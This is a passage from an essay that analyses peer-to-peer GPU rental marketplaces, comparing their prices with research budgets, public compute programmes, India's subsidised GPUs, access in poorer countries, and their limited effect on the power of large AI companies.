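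Projects that compare training methods cost more because they involve many runs. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) used 2,400 A100-hours, split between rented GPUs and a university cluster, which comes close to using up the grant. About 1,700 of those hours went on larger runs that the paper doesn't use as evidence for its main measure. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, puts the cost of reproducing its experiments at $25,000 to $35,000 at on-demand prices. A marketplace might halve that, but it would still be three times the grant.

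| Work | GPU time | Approximate marketplace cost |
|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder (*Crosscoding Through Time*) | 6 A100-hours | $10 |
| Activation patching (*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*) | 18 H100-hours | $54 |
| Whole project (*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*) | 600 A100-hours | $990 |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter model (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 768 H100-hours | $2,300 |
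| Whole project (*Which Geometry on Which Layer?*) | 2,400 A100-hours and 100 H100-hours | $4,300 |
| Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 2,880 H100-hours | $8,700 |
| Whole project (*Follow the Winners*) | about 6,000 hours, mixed | $15,000 |

The title *$100K or 100 Days* refers to training Pythia-1B, the 1-billion-parameter model in the table. A lab could buy four H100s for $130,000 and train the model in 8 days, or buy two RTX 3090s for $4,000 and wait 108 days. Renting four H100s in one machine for 8 days costs about $2,300, so a lab that needs only a single run can finish it quickly without buying the H100s.

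Larger models are out of reach, even with very efficient methods. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards at a stated cost of $6,900. They estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, another small open model, would cost $719,000. But the $6,900 works out to 31 cents per GPU-hour, less than half the typical Vast.ai price in November 2026. At the Vast.ai price, the 22,514 GPU-hours would have cost about $15,000. An investment firm donated the GPU time, and the team used up to 96 cards in one cluster, so someone with the same number of scattered cards couldn't simply copy the method.

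For very small projects, researchers may not need a grant. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), independent researcher Joyjeet Singh reproduced a published result with four training runs on rented GPUs, each costing about $6, and did all the testing on a laptop. His best model reached 94% of its goals, compared with 84% for the original. However, he could afford to train that version only once, and the difference wasn't statistically significant with 50 test episodes, so a firmer result would have needed more runs.

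Cheaper GPUs also do little for research on closed models, which researchers can use only through the developer's paid service. *FindStatBench* (2026) tested language models on mathematical programming for about $51 in model fees and used a laptop for everything else. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) cost about $620 in fees and used no rented GPU.

In other projects, GPUs are only part of the bill. *AppliedScientist* (2026) tested an AI system for revising scientific papers. The evaluation took 270 GPU-hours and about $2,000, most of it for access to a language model, and the budget limited the test to 30 papers. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) put the cost of a month of AI-assisted biology research at $7,703. GPUs made up 52% of that, with 2,020 A100-hours at $2 per hour. Akash's average price would have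 reduced the GPU cost by about 25% and the total cost by 13%.

### Whether more compute makes research more successful

Papers that used more compute tend to get more citations, but studies disagree about how much compute matters. Hao and colleagues looked at 5,889 accepted papers about foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Citations rose with the total speed of the GPUs, but only modestly with their number. At ICLR, the one conference in the study that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used less compute on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar. This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that greater GPU power "translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues".

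The data are also incomplete, since only about 17% of the papers reported how many GPUs the research used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

Chen and colleagues studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. They recorded the largest GPU setup each paper reported and ranked its citations against those of papers on the same topic from the same year. After adjusting for conference, team size and the number of organisations involved, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. The top fifth of papers by compute accounted for 84–90% of the computing power but only 27–32% of the citations.

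Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the methods. Famous labs have more GPUs and more readers, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations may partly reflect reputation and resources. Chen and colleagues remove some of this effect. They also use ranks, which limit the influence of a few papers with very high citation counts. When they use raw citation counts, ten times the computing power is associated with 61% more citations.

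Both studies are correlational, so neither can establish that GPUs cause success. If the 3.5-point association were entirely causal, moving from one RTX 3090 to four A100s would raise an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the citation results cover only published papers, so they omit projects that researchers never started because they had no GPUs. Those are the projects that a cheap marketplace would be most likely to make possible.

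In an earlier survey of more than 500 people, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that academics and industry researchers were about equally worried about having too little compute. *Resource Democratization*, a paper based on the same survey, reports that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. The heaviest users of compute, who are also the most likely to need clusters, worried most about getting enough of it.

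### Free public compute

Researchers can sometimes use GPUs for free. *AquiLLM* (2026), which tested a system for answering questions about scientific documents, estimates that renting an H100 during business hours would cost $350–620 a month from a specialist cloud and $1,230–1,940 from a hyperscaler. The project instead used a free allocation from ACCESS, a US programme that shares out time on publicly funded computers.

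The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers something similar for AI. It began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), and offers federally funded computers as well as contributions from companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that include about 1,360 H100-class GPUs and nearly 900 A100s, although other programmes share some of them. By comparison, Akash averaged 334 GPUs of all kinds in early 2026. Voltage Park, a neocloud, is contributing a million H100-hours to NAIRR, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). At Akash's average price, these hours would be worth $2.7 million, more than half of what Akash's customers had ever spent on the network.

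Applicants don't pay money, but they have to write a proposal and wait for a decision. A standard proposal is just under three pages long. Requests that arrive by the 15th usually get a decision by the end of the following month, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months, plus one to three weeks to get started. Projects of up to three months can use a faster route, with a review within two weeks.

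Users must work through an eligible US-based organisation and make their results openly available. Companies may qualify, but independent researchers and people working abroad generally don't. The programme can also change at short notice. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the contributions from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause".

For a planned project, waiting three months to save $5,000 is often a good deal. A marketplace is more useful to someone who has a deadline in two weeks or can't predict how much compute an experiment will need. Gil and Jha point out that exploratory AI research fits badly with proposals that have to specify the work in advance. Researchers could also test an idea on a few rented GPUs, then apply for a free allocation with measurements of how much compute they need.

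Free compute doesn't automatically reach the researchers with the least money. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. These universities also have more money of their own. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* puts median research spending at $11.6 million for their computer science departments and $3.0 million for those at R2 universities, the next tier. Renting on a marketplace at least doesn't require a successful proposal, so a small college with a little money can rent on the same terms as Stanford.

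NAIRR is now becoming permanent. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but in September NSF announced an operations centre to run it. NSF also said the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead the centre with $35 million over five years. The future of ACCESS is less certain because its current funding ends in 2027, according to Allen and Taufer.

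### What startups buy

Startups can usually choose what to rent, so a lower price can change their behaviour immediately. The best evidence that they use these markets is Vast.ai's 14,000 monthly paying customers. *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* reports that Brex, which manages business spending, ranked the platform 11th among the fastest-growing software vendors of 2025, and that Ramp, a similar company, named it a "breakout" vendor in March 2026.

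These rankings are better evidence than sign-ups because they are based on payments by businesses. But they measure growth, and fast growth is easier from a small base. Vast.ai's announcement refers to "85,000+ businesses" that tell "the same story". These are the businesses whose spending Ramp and Brex track, and most of them may never have used Vast.ai.

Customers pay an estimated $4 million a month, an average of about $290 each, or about $70 if Vast.ai's reported revenue already includes the hosts' share. At the price of an H100 on Akash, that would rent one for between 26 and 105 hours a month. A few large customers could account for much of the total, in which case the typical customer spends even less.

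Vast.ai doesn't say what kinds of work its customers do, and describes them only as "researchers, startups, and enterprises". Ramp categorizes the company as "Agent hosting". Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, and Ramp says businesses are moving them from prototypes into regular use. This suggests that many business customers run finished models, though a spending category is only indirect evidence of how they use the GPUs.

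A company that builds its product on an open-weight model can save money by renting GPUs through these marketplaces. Running one H100 all month costs about $2,000 at Akash's average price and $5,000 at Amazon's list price. The company could even rent a second H100 from a different host, in case the first fails, and still pay less than for one at Amazon. It can't do this if its customers' contracts forbid sending their data to unknown hosts. A company with only occasional requests would do better to pay by the token.

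A contract becomes more attractive as a startup grows. In March 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, whether or not the customer used it. A useful hour on a marketplace cost $3.02 in November, so the contract is cheaper if the GPU is busy more than about 78% of the time. This threshold is rough because the two prices are from different months. Successful customers with steady demand may therefore move to neoclouds, while those with irregular workloads have more reason to stay on the marketplaces.

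Companies that train large models need a cluster from the start. Even 64 H100s, a small cluster by industry standards, would cost about $110,000 a month at that contract price. That is nearly 400 times the higher estimate of what an average Vast.ai customer spends.

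## What the marketplaces offer poorer countries

When advocates say that open GPU markets would give poorer countries "access" to AI compute, they could mean any of three things. People in a country can use compute, wherever the machines are. The country can host machines, which brings in rent and can keep sensitive data at home. Or the country can control its compute, so that no foreign company or government can cut it off. If a startup in Accra rents a GPU in Czechia, the startup can use compute, but Ghana neither hosts nor controls the GPU.

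### Where the chips are

Liberman and Liberman write that the United States "controls" about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and China around 15%. They give no source, but the numbers match *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which estimated where the world's known AI supercomputers were in March 2025, weighted by performance. That study says the United States "hosts" the 75%, and adds that a machine's location doesn't determine who can use it, since many are rented out through the cloud, or who owns it, since some owners are based in other countries. China's share may also be too low, because Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound.

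Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, calculated from customs records in October 2026, that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can be unreliable too. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling.

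These figures leave 18% for everyone else, nearly twice the share the Libermans give, but much of that is in rich countries. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America together at 3%, though about a quarter of the world's people live there.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), counted the places where customers can rent AI chips from nine large cloud companies, which have about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the companies' 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) had AI chips, and that these 132 were in 33 countries. In nine of those countries, the chips were suitable only for inference. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

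The count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000, so the United States has only 26 of the 132. It also leaves out small local clouds, so a country with no regions may still have some GPUs. An earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), named the groups that such a count produces. The Compute North has chips for training, the Compute South has chips better suited to inference, and the Compute Desert has neither.

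### Renting from abroad

People in the Compute Desert can still use AI. More than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), although OpenAI's data centres are mostly elsewhere. The World Bank also calls compute "highly tradable across borders". Something other than distance must therefore explain why low-income countries bought approximately none of the cloud services that the United States exported in 2023, and why lower-middle-income countries bought 2%.

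The marketplaces may offer poorer countries lower prices. According to the World Bank, sub-Saharan Africa has 16% of the world's people and 2% of its economic output. If world output is about $13,500 per person, the region's output per person is roughly $1,700 a year, or $4.70 a day. The same calculation gives about $250 a day for the United States. The table compares these incomes with the November 2026 marketplace prices and Amazon's September list price.

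| 100 hours on | Cost | Days of average income, sub-Saharan Africa | Days of average income, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, Vast.ai | $20 | 4 | 0.1 |
| RTX 5090, Vast.ai | $67 | 14 | 0.3 |
| A100, Akash | $149 | 32 | 0.6 |
| H100, Akash | $273 | 59 | 1.1 |
| H100, Amazon | $688 | 148 | 2.8 |

The saving from choosing Akash over Amazon equals about three months' average income in sub-Saharan Africa and less than two days' in the United States. This is the best argument for the marketplaces in poorer countries, because an African project might not happen without a discount that an American lab might ignore. Small jobs are affordable even on a very low income. For example, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples costs about $2 in GPU time.

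*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate compute. It also describes two obstacles that a low dollar price doesn't remove.

Buyers in poorer countries face currency risk. If a country's currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, a GPU priced in dollars costs 50% more in local money. Paying with cryptocurrency may help someone whose bank card doesn't work abroad, but it doesn't remove this risk. Akash customers pay from a dollar-pegged credit, so they face the same exchange rate as Amazon's customers. A network's own coin can be worse, as when Gonka told users in November 2026 not to trade its coin, GNK.

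Companies working in many less common languages also need more computing, because models split the same text into more tokens in those languages than in English. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, a company working in it would pay 20% more for the same text on a marketplace with a 60% discount than an English-language company pays at full price. It could reduce the difference by choosing a model that needs fewer tokens for its language, if one exists.

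### When the connection costs more than the GPU

A researcher with 500 gigabytes of medical scans and a 20 Mbps connection would need

500 billion × 8 bits ÷ 20 million bits per second = 200,000 seconds

or about 56 hours, to upload them. Paying for the data could be harder than waiting. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) relays a World Bank estimate that one gigabyte cost about 5% of average monthly income across Africa in 2023. At that rate 500 gigabytes would cost 25 months' income, or around 13 times as much as 100 hours on an Akash H100. Universities with fixed lines pay much less per gigabyte, and so do people who buy in bulk, but a researcher relying on mobile data couldn't consider it.

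Most text projects don't have this problem. The 5,000 fine-tuning examples come to about 20 megabytes, which would upload in eight seconds. The model is far larger, but the rented machine can download it directly over the host's connection. So slow internet mainly hurts projects with a lot of local data, such as scans, satellite images or recordings of a language that existing models handle badly. Often, nobody in a richer country will do these projects instead.

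There is very little published evidence that people in poorer countries rent from these markets. Vast.ai describes its customers only in general terms, and its growth rankings come from Ramp and Brex, which mainly serve American businesses. Some customers surely live in poorer countries, since the prices are attractive and anyone who can pay may sign up. But the claim that peer-to-peer markets are opening up AI in the Global South is still mostly unproven.

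Lower prices also won't help people who don't know how to use a GPU server. The World Bank finds that free credits from the large clouds often go unused in developing countries because too few people have the technical skills. Renting through a marketplace takes even more skill.

### India's subsidised GPUs

India's government instead pays part of the bill when approved startups, researchers and public bodies rent GPUs from private Indian cloud companies. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) puts the supply at more than 38,000 GPUs, nearly twice as many as on Vast.ai, and the price at around ₹65 an hour.

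At roughly ₹90 to the dollar, ₹65 is 72 cents, but that price isn't for an H100. The blog veda.ng, which compiles parliamentary answers and press reports, traces the price to cheaper chips such as Nvidia's L4. The lowest bid for an H100 in the government's May 2025 tender was ₹153 an hour on demand.

One reported deal shows what a large customer might pay. Sarvam AI, an Indian startup building a 120-billion-parameter model, was to get six months' use of 4,096 H100s for ₹2.47 billion, of which the government would cover ₹0.99 billion. That works out to about ₹138 per GPU-hour before the subsidy and ₹83 (around 92 cents) after it. The subsidized price is a third of Akash's average in November 2026, partly because H100 rents rose sharply after the tender. The deal also covers 12 times as many GPUs as Akash had available, on average, in early 2026.

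Much of the capacity isn't in use. According to press reports collected by veda.ng, customers were using 7,418 of the 33,099 GPUs that cloud companies had committed, or 22%. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and customers who couldn't afford their share of the bill. The government has also announced more GPUs than are available. According to Digital India, the minister responsible promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks" in February 2026, but Singh still gave the total as just over 38,000 at the end of June.

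Even at 22%, the scheme had about 60 times as many GPUs in use as Akash's 119 in June. But it reached far fewer customers than Vast.ai. The parliamentary figures list 305 recipients, some possibly more than once. Applicants need approval, and one consultant told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases makes fine-tuning risky. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, worries that first-come-first-served allocation favours institutions already good at writing proposals. A student who needs one GPU tonight would be better off on an open marketplace, which has none of these problems.

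India's scheme does more to support local hosting, because Indian companies own the machines. It also lets customers pay in rupees, which Subbarao counts among its advantages. But few poorer countries could afford anything similar to the wider AI programme, for which the Indian government approved ₹104 billion (about $1.15 billion). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes that they share public facilities instead, with development banks and donors helping to pay.

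A donor could also buy compute for researchers directly on the marketplaces. At Akash's average price, $1 million would buy 100 H100-hours each for about 3,600 researchers. The World Bank warns that compute vouchers tend to go to established startups and prestigious universities, so a donor would have to keep the application very simple to reach other people.

None of this would do much to change which countries lead in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicted that efforts to widen access would help with compute in general but would not meaningfully reduce the research divide, partly because skilled people are concentrated in the same places as the chips. Subbarao adds that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a thin training corpus in Indian languages.

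### Becoming a host

Renting out a gaming card could be worth much more to someone in Lagos than to someone in Los Angeles. An RTX 3090 on Vast.ai can earn $1.85 a day after electricity costs, about 40% of the average daily income in sub-Saharan Africa.

But the host first has to buy the card. A used RTX 3090 costs $700, or five months' average income, before import duty and the rest of the computer. Earning back the $700 would take more than a year of constant rental. Almost no individual could afford a new data-centre GPU. The World Bank puts the price of one Nvidia Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000, or around 20 years' average income.

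Electricity is the next obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that almost 600 million people in Africa have no electricity, and that only a quarter of Nigeria's installed generating capacity is available. A power cut ends a customer's job and lowers the host's reliability score. A generator would keep the card running, but the host loses money if electricity costs more than 42 cents per kilowatt-hour, because the card draws 0.35 kilowatts and earns the host 14.7 cents an hour after Vast.ai's commission. Fuel for a small generator can easily cost that much per kilowatt-hour.

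The host also needs a good connection. At 20 Mbps, a 32-billion-parameter model takes seven hours to download. Most renters would choose another host.

For these reasons, a data centre with reliable power and fibre is a more likely host than a household, but such data centres are scarce in the poorest countries. By the World Bank's count, low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space. Building more would strain weak grids. Ethiopia's power stations can produce about 9,500 megawatts, while one planned data centre in Texas would use up to 1,400 megawatts.

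I haven't found a breakdown of marketplace hosts by country, but their location couldn't change the global distribution of AI compute much. If Africa and Latin America had 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, they had about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Moving every GPU on Vast.ai there would add at most 20,000, even if all of them were H100s.

Local hosts also don't guarantee local access. A host in Nairobi rents its GPU to whoever pays, and most customers with money are abroad. Kenya would gain some export income, but a Kenyan student would pay the same price as before.

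### What renting does to dependence

Hawkins and colleagues assess a country's control over compute by asking where the machines are, who owns the data centres and who makes the chips. For the startup in Accra, the machine is in Czechia, a stranger owns it, and Nvidia made the chip. The startup can now rent from many foreign owners instead of one, but it also depends on Vast.ai, an American company, to find the machine and handle the payment.

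Being able to rent from many hosts still has some value. If one host raises its price or shuts down, the startup can move to another, especially if it uses an open-weight model and standard software. Brookings (2026) recommends that governments try to have several suppliers and make sure they can switch between them, an approach it calls "managed interdependence", because almost no country can produce everything that AI requires. A marketplace gives governments more GPU owners to choose from, but not more chipmakers.

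Hosting AI compute at home doesn't guarantee a government control over it either. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI-related activity takes place with where the companies behind it are based. Vietnam has four kinds of supply-chain activity on its territory, but Vietnamese companies are involved in only one. Switzerland has one kind on its territory, while nine are linked to Swiss companies. The report points out that neither hosting the activity nor being home to the companies is enough to give a government control. The large suppliers now sell "sovereign" AI services to worried governments, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often "reconfigure" a country's dependence. Renting through a marketplace changes that dependence in much the same way.

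### If a large provider leaves

The Libermans' best argument is that sanctions, new regulations and local laws already make AI services unavailable in some places, and that businesses built on a few providers can lose them overnight. A small supply of computing power that nobody can switch off might then be very valuable, even if it is slow and a little expensive.

Peer-to-peer GPU marketplaces are affordable enough for a modest service. The 16 H100s needed to run DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $32,000 a month at Akash's average price. For that amount, a health ministry that lost its American AI provider could keep an important service running, provided it had already prepared an open-weight model to take over.

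But a withdrawal would affect many customers at once. If the users of India's 7,418 subsidised GPUs all had to move to Vast.ai, they would need more than a third of its cards, and most of the cards on the platform are probably unsuitable. Prices could rise quickly, as they did when Pearl miners arrived. A host can also leave at any time, because it has no duty to serve a ministry in an emergency.

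Vast.ai has to obey American sanctions law, just as Amazon does, so a marketplace company like it helps least when a country is under sanctions. It would be more useful if a large provider left because the country was unprofitable or had passed a law the provider disliked. A token network such as Akash would be harder for one government to close, since a blockchain records the orders and the providers are in different countries. But each provider still has to follow its own country's laws, and the customer needs a way to buy the tokens or credits.

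A government that wants a reliable fallback could buy the machines. At $130,000 for four H100s, 16 would cost about $520,000 before electricity, staff and networking, the same as renting 16 on Akash for 16 months. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a similar idea on a larger scale, with countries pooling a deliberately small amount of compute so that they could manage if they left a foreign supplier. Countries that owned their machines would still need Nvidia for replacements, but no host could withdraw the machines during a crisis.

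## Whether wider access to modest compute reduces concentrated power

Whether cheap GPUs take any power away from the large companies depends on which power is at issue. Four matter here:

- setting rental prices well above cost
- refusing to serve someone
- having the most capable models
- using that lead to shape rules and markets.

Different companies hold different kinds of power over AI. Amazon has far more influence than Anthropic over the price of a GPU, while Anthropic, which owns almost no hardware, decides who may use Claude. Advocates of peer-to-peer markets make a weak claim, that a marketplace restrains the large providers by giving customers an alternative, and a strong claim, that scattered hosts will replace those providers. Either claim could be right about one kind of power and wrong about another.

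### Rental prices

TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network*, an article on a cryptocurrency community site, makes the weak claim: "When alternatives exist, Big Tech can't dictate all the terms." How much an alternative restrains prices depends mostly on its size.

Economists have a standard model for this. One dominant firm sets its price, and a fringe of small sellers takes that price as given. If the dominant firm raises its price, it loses sales in two ways, because customers buy less and the fringe supplies more. The percentage of its sales that it loses for each 1% increase is its residual elasticity:

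residual elasticity = (market elasticity + fringe share × fringe supply elasticity) ÷ (1 − fringe share)

Market elasticity is the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Fringe supply elasticity is the percentage by which the fringe's supply grows. The division by (1 − fringe share) is there because the lost sales come out of the dominant firm's part of the market, which is smaller than the whole. The firm keeps raising its price until the extra margin no longer makes up for the lost sales, which happens when

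markup = 1 ÷ residual elasticity

with the markup measured as a share of the price. The table uses a market elasticity of 1.5 and a fringe supply elasticity of 2. Both are illustrative.

| Fringe share | Residual elasticity | Markup | Price of something that costs $1 to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 66.7% | $3.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.50 | 66.5% | $2.99 |
| 1% | 1.54 | 65.1% | $2.87 |
| 20% | 2.38 | 42.1% | $1.73 |
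| 50% | 5.00 | 20.0% | $1.25 |

Vast.ai has at most 0.1% of the world's AI compute, and a share that small would lower the price by about a cent. Its share of the rental market is larger, since much of the world's compute isn't for rent. But even if only a tenth of it were for rent, Vast.ai would have 1% of the market and customers would save about 4%.

In the model, a 0.1% fringe would leave the markup at 62% even if its supply elasticity rose from 2 to 100, at which point a 10% price increase would make the fringe grow elevenfold. This elasticity represents customers' threat to leave, which an advocate could argue matters more than the number who have already left. Vast.ai's supply is much less responsive than that. It grew by 48% in a year when the number of paying customers rose about fourteenfold.

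The model's main fault is that it assumes a single dominant firm, which GPU rental doesn't have. Amazon can lose customers to Google, Microsoft and the neoclouds, and that competition has already had a large effect on prices. In October 2026, neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, less than half of Amazon's list price. The model also assumes that sellers can expand, but in a shortage they can't, and the price depends on how many GPUs exist. Adding 0.1% to the supply would then lower the price by only about 0.07% if the market elasticity is 1.5, or a fifth of a cent per hour for an H100 at the neocloud price.

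The weak claim is more plausible for customers the neoclouds don't want, such as someone who needs a single GPU for an afternoon. The marketplaces have a much larger share of that business, and of gaming card rentals, so they probably do hold down prices for both. Large customers don't benefit, because cloud companies negotiate separate prices with them.

The bottom row of the table shows the future David Liberman describes, in which a community network has half the market. Prices would fall sharply, but only if the hosts competed with each other. If the network's rules set one price for all hosts, the network would be the dominant firm.

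### Being refused service

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was switching off its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user. The US government had ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access on national security grounds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic at the end of the month. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

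No marketplace could have given those customers Fable 5 back, because no host has its parameters. But customers can rent GPUs to run an open-weight model instead, which makes a provider's refusal to serve them less damaging. Suppose a translation company makes $100,000 a month using a closed model and would make $80,000 using an open-weight one on rented GPUs. With this fallback, losing its provider would cost the company $20,000 a month plus the cost of switching, rather than $100,000 a month. The provider can therefore demand much less by threatening to cut the company off.

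Even a small marketplace can protect a company that a provider has singled out, because the company needs only enough capacity for itself. DeepSeek-R1, for example, can run on 16 H100s, which is less than 0.1% of the number of GPUs Vast.ai lists. Restraining a price that millions of customers pay takes enough capacity to attract a good part of them. A small market therefore offers the most protection when a provider cuts off one critic or competitor, and the least when a provider leaves a whole country.

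In most cases, the refused company could also go to another large cloud or a neocloud. A peer-to-peer market helps it only if these also refuse or won't take such a small customer. Some people won't need to rent compute at all. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, describes prima.cpp, free software that splits a 70-billion-parameter model across home devices. Its developers tested it on two laptops, a desktop and a phone. It is too slow for a busy service, but no provider can cut off a user's access to it.

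### The lead in capability

Compute can matter in absolute or relative terms. A clinic that wants its notes summarised only needs a model that does this well, even if OpenAI has a much better one. Cheap GPUs and open-weight models can make the clinic independent of the leading developers for that job. But when two companies sell programming assistants to the same customers, relative capability matters because most customers will choose the better product. A small company that doubles its compute still falls behind a rival that quadruples its own.

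Even if Vast.ai's compute had grown as fast as the world's total in 2025, OpenAI's lead over Vast.ai would have widened by about a third, because OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the total.

The weak claim therefore holds for a growing list of ordinary jobs, while the leading developers keep an advantage in whatever is newest and hardest. The value of that advantage depends on how quickly open-weight models follow. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* puts Covenant-72B 18 to 24 months behind centralised models. That estimate is too generous, because 18 to 24 months is roughly the age of the two models it uses for comparison, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and both score much higher than Covenant-72B on the MMLU exam questions. The Meta model that Covenant-72B did match came out in 2023.

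The open-weight models people would want as a fallback come mainly from large sponsors. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released models that took far more compute than any marketplace could supply. Even INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained with help from hundreds of scattered machines, started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The independent Marin project also has a wealthy sponsor.

Whoever funds an open-weight model can't recall it once people have copied it, so people can keep using it, but the funder can stop releasing new ones. If the compute used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year and the best open-weight model stayed the same for two years, frontier runs would grow 25-fold. The old model could still summarise notes but would be a poor basis for a competing business. A peer-to-peer market therefore makes people less dependent on GPU owners, but they still depend on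 whoever trains the models.

### A federation as a political actor

Pooled training could change that if it let strangers train good models themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the best argument for its political importance. He has followed the subject for years in his newsletter, Import AI, and unlike many others who make this argument, he isn't selling a token.

In April 2025, Clark pointed out that much AI policy assumes only a few organisations can gather the compute to train powerful systems. He said that if pooled training produced valuable models, "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" would become a new kind of player. He also predicted a pooled run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was in training by then.

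Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, called training on pooled compute "a political technology". About five companies determined the frontier at the time, and he thought there might be ten in the coming years. Universities, governments and independent groups weren't doing any frontier training runs, and pooling their compute would give them a way to start. He argued that the implications would grow as these groups got closer to the frontier, even if they never quite caught up.

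In *ImportAI 449*, written after the Covenant-72B results came out, Clark contrasted "compute singletons" such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with a "larger federated collective". But he noted that the run had used about 160 chips, while frontier models take tens or hundreds of thousands. He could imagine a division of labour in which models from pooled training run on people's own devices and proprietary models run mostly in the cloud.

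The difference in scale is hard to overcome. Each participant in the Covenant run had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s. A federation would need roughly 95,000 such participants to match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and Covenant had 17 on average. Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, a lag of just over four years at the frontier's growth rate of fivefold a year.

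In a reply to Clark in the online magazine Fair Observer, an advocate argues that sceptics were wrong first about whether pooled training was possible, then about its cost, then about its scale, and that Epoch's figures show the gap closing. The figures did show this when Epoch published them, but pooled training has grown more slowly since. Epoch's own view is between Clark's and the advocate's. It expects better algorithms and hardware to keep pooled training from trailing very far behind, and thinks this may lead to larger open models than would otherwise exist.

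Publishing those models would help the clinic and the translation company, because anyone could use them. But Google could use them too, along with any new method in the accompanying paper, so the federation would gain no lead. If it kept its models private to gain a lead, it would become another closed developer, though it would still buy compute in an unusual way.

A federation also has to agree on what to train, which is easier for ten universities than for 95,000 strangers. Own Your Mind concludes that the Covenant run was decentralised "between research labs, not between individuals", given the cost of eight B200s. That would still change who takes part, though not in the way advocates describe when they talk about idle gaming PCs.

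### Shaping rules and markets

The June 2026 standoff also shows how a lead in capability gives companies political influence. The US government dealt directly with Anthropic and OpenAI because they had models it considered worth restricting. This made them targets, but they also got to negotiate over who could use the most capable AI, while their customers waited for the outcome. Renting eight GPUs does not give a company that influence, however cheap the GPUs are.

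The lead also affects markets, because a developer with the best model can move into its customers' businesses. The Liberman brothers warn of this danger, citing Instagram's copying of Snapchat. Renting GPUs doesn't prevent it if the developer's better model gives it a better product.

Researchers with a few thousand dollars for compute can gain some influence by producing evidence. They can test open-weight models, find faults and give lawmakers an alternative to what companies tell them, but they can't examine a closed model in the same way on a rented GPU. This supports the weak claim only slightly, and the strong claim depends on the federation reaching the frontier first.

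### Who controls the marketplaces

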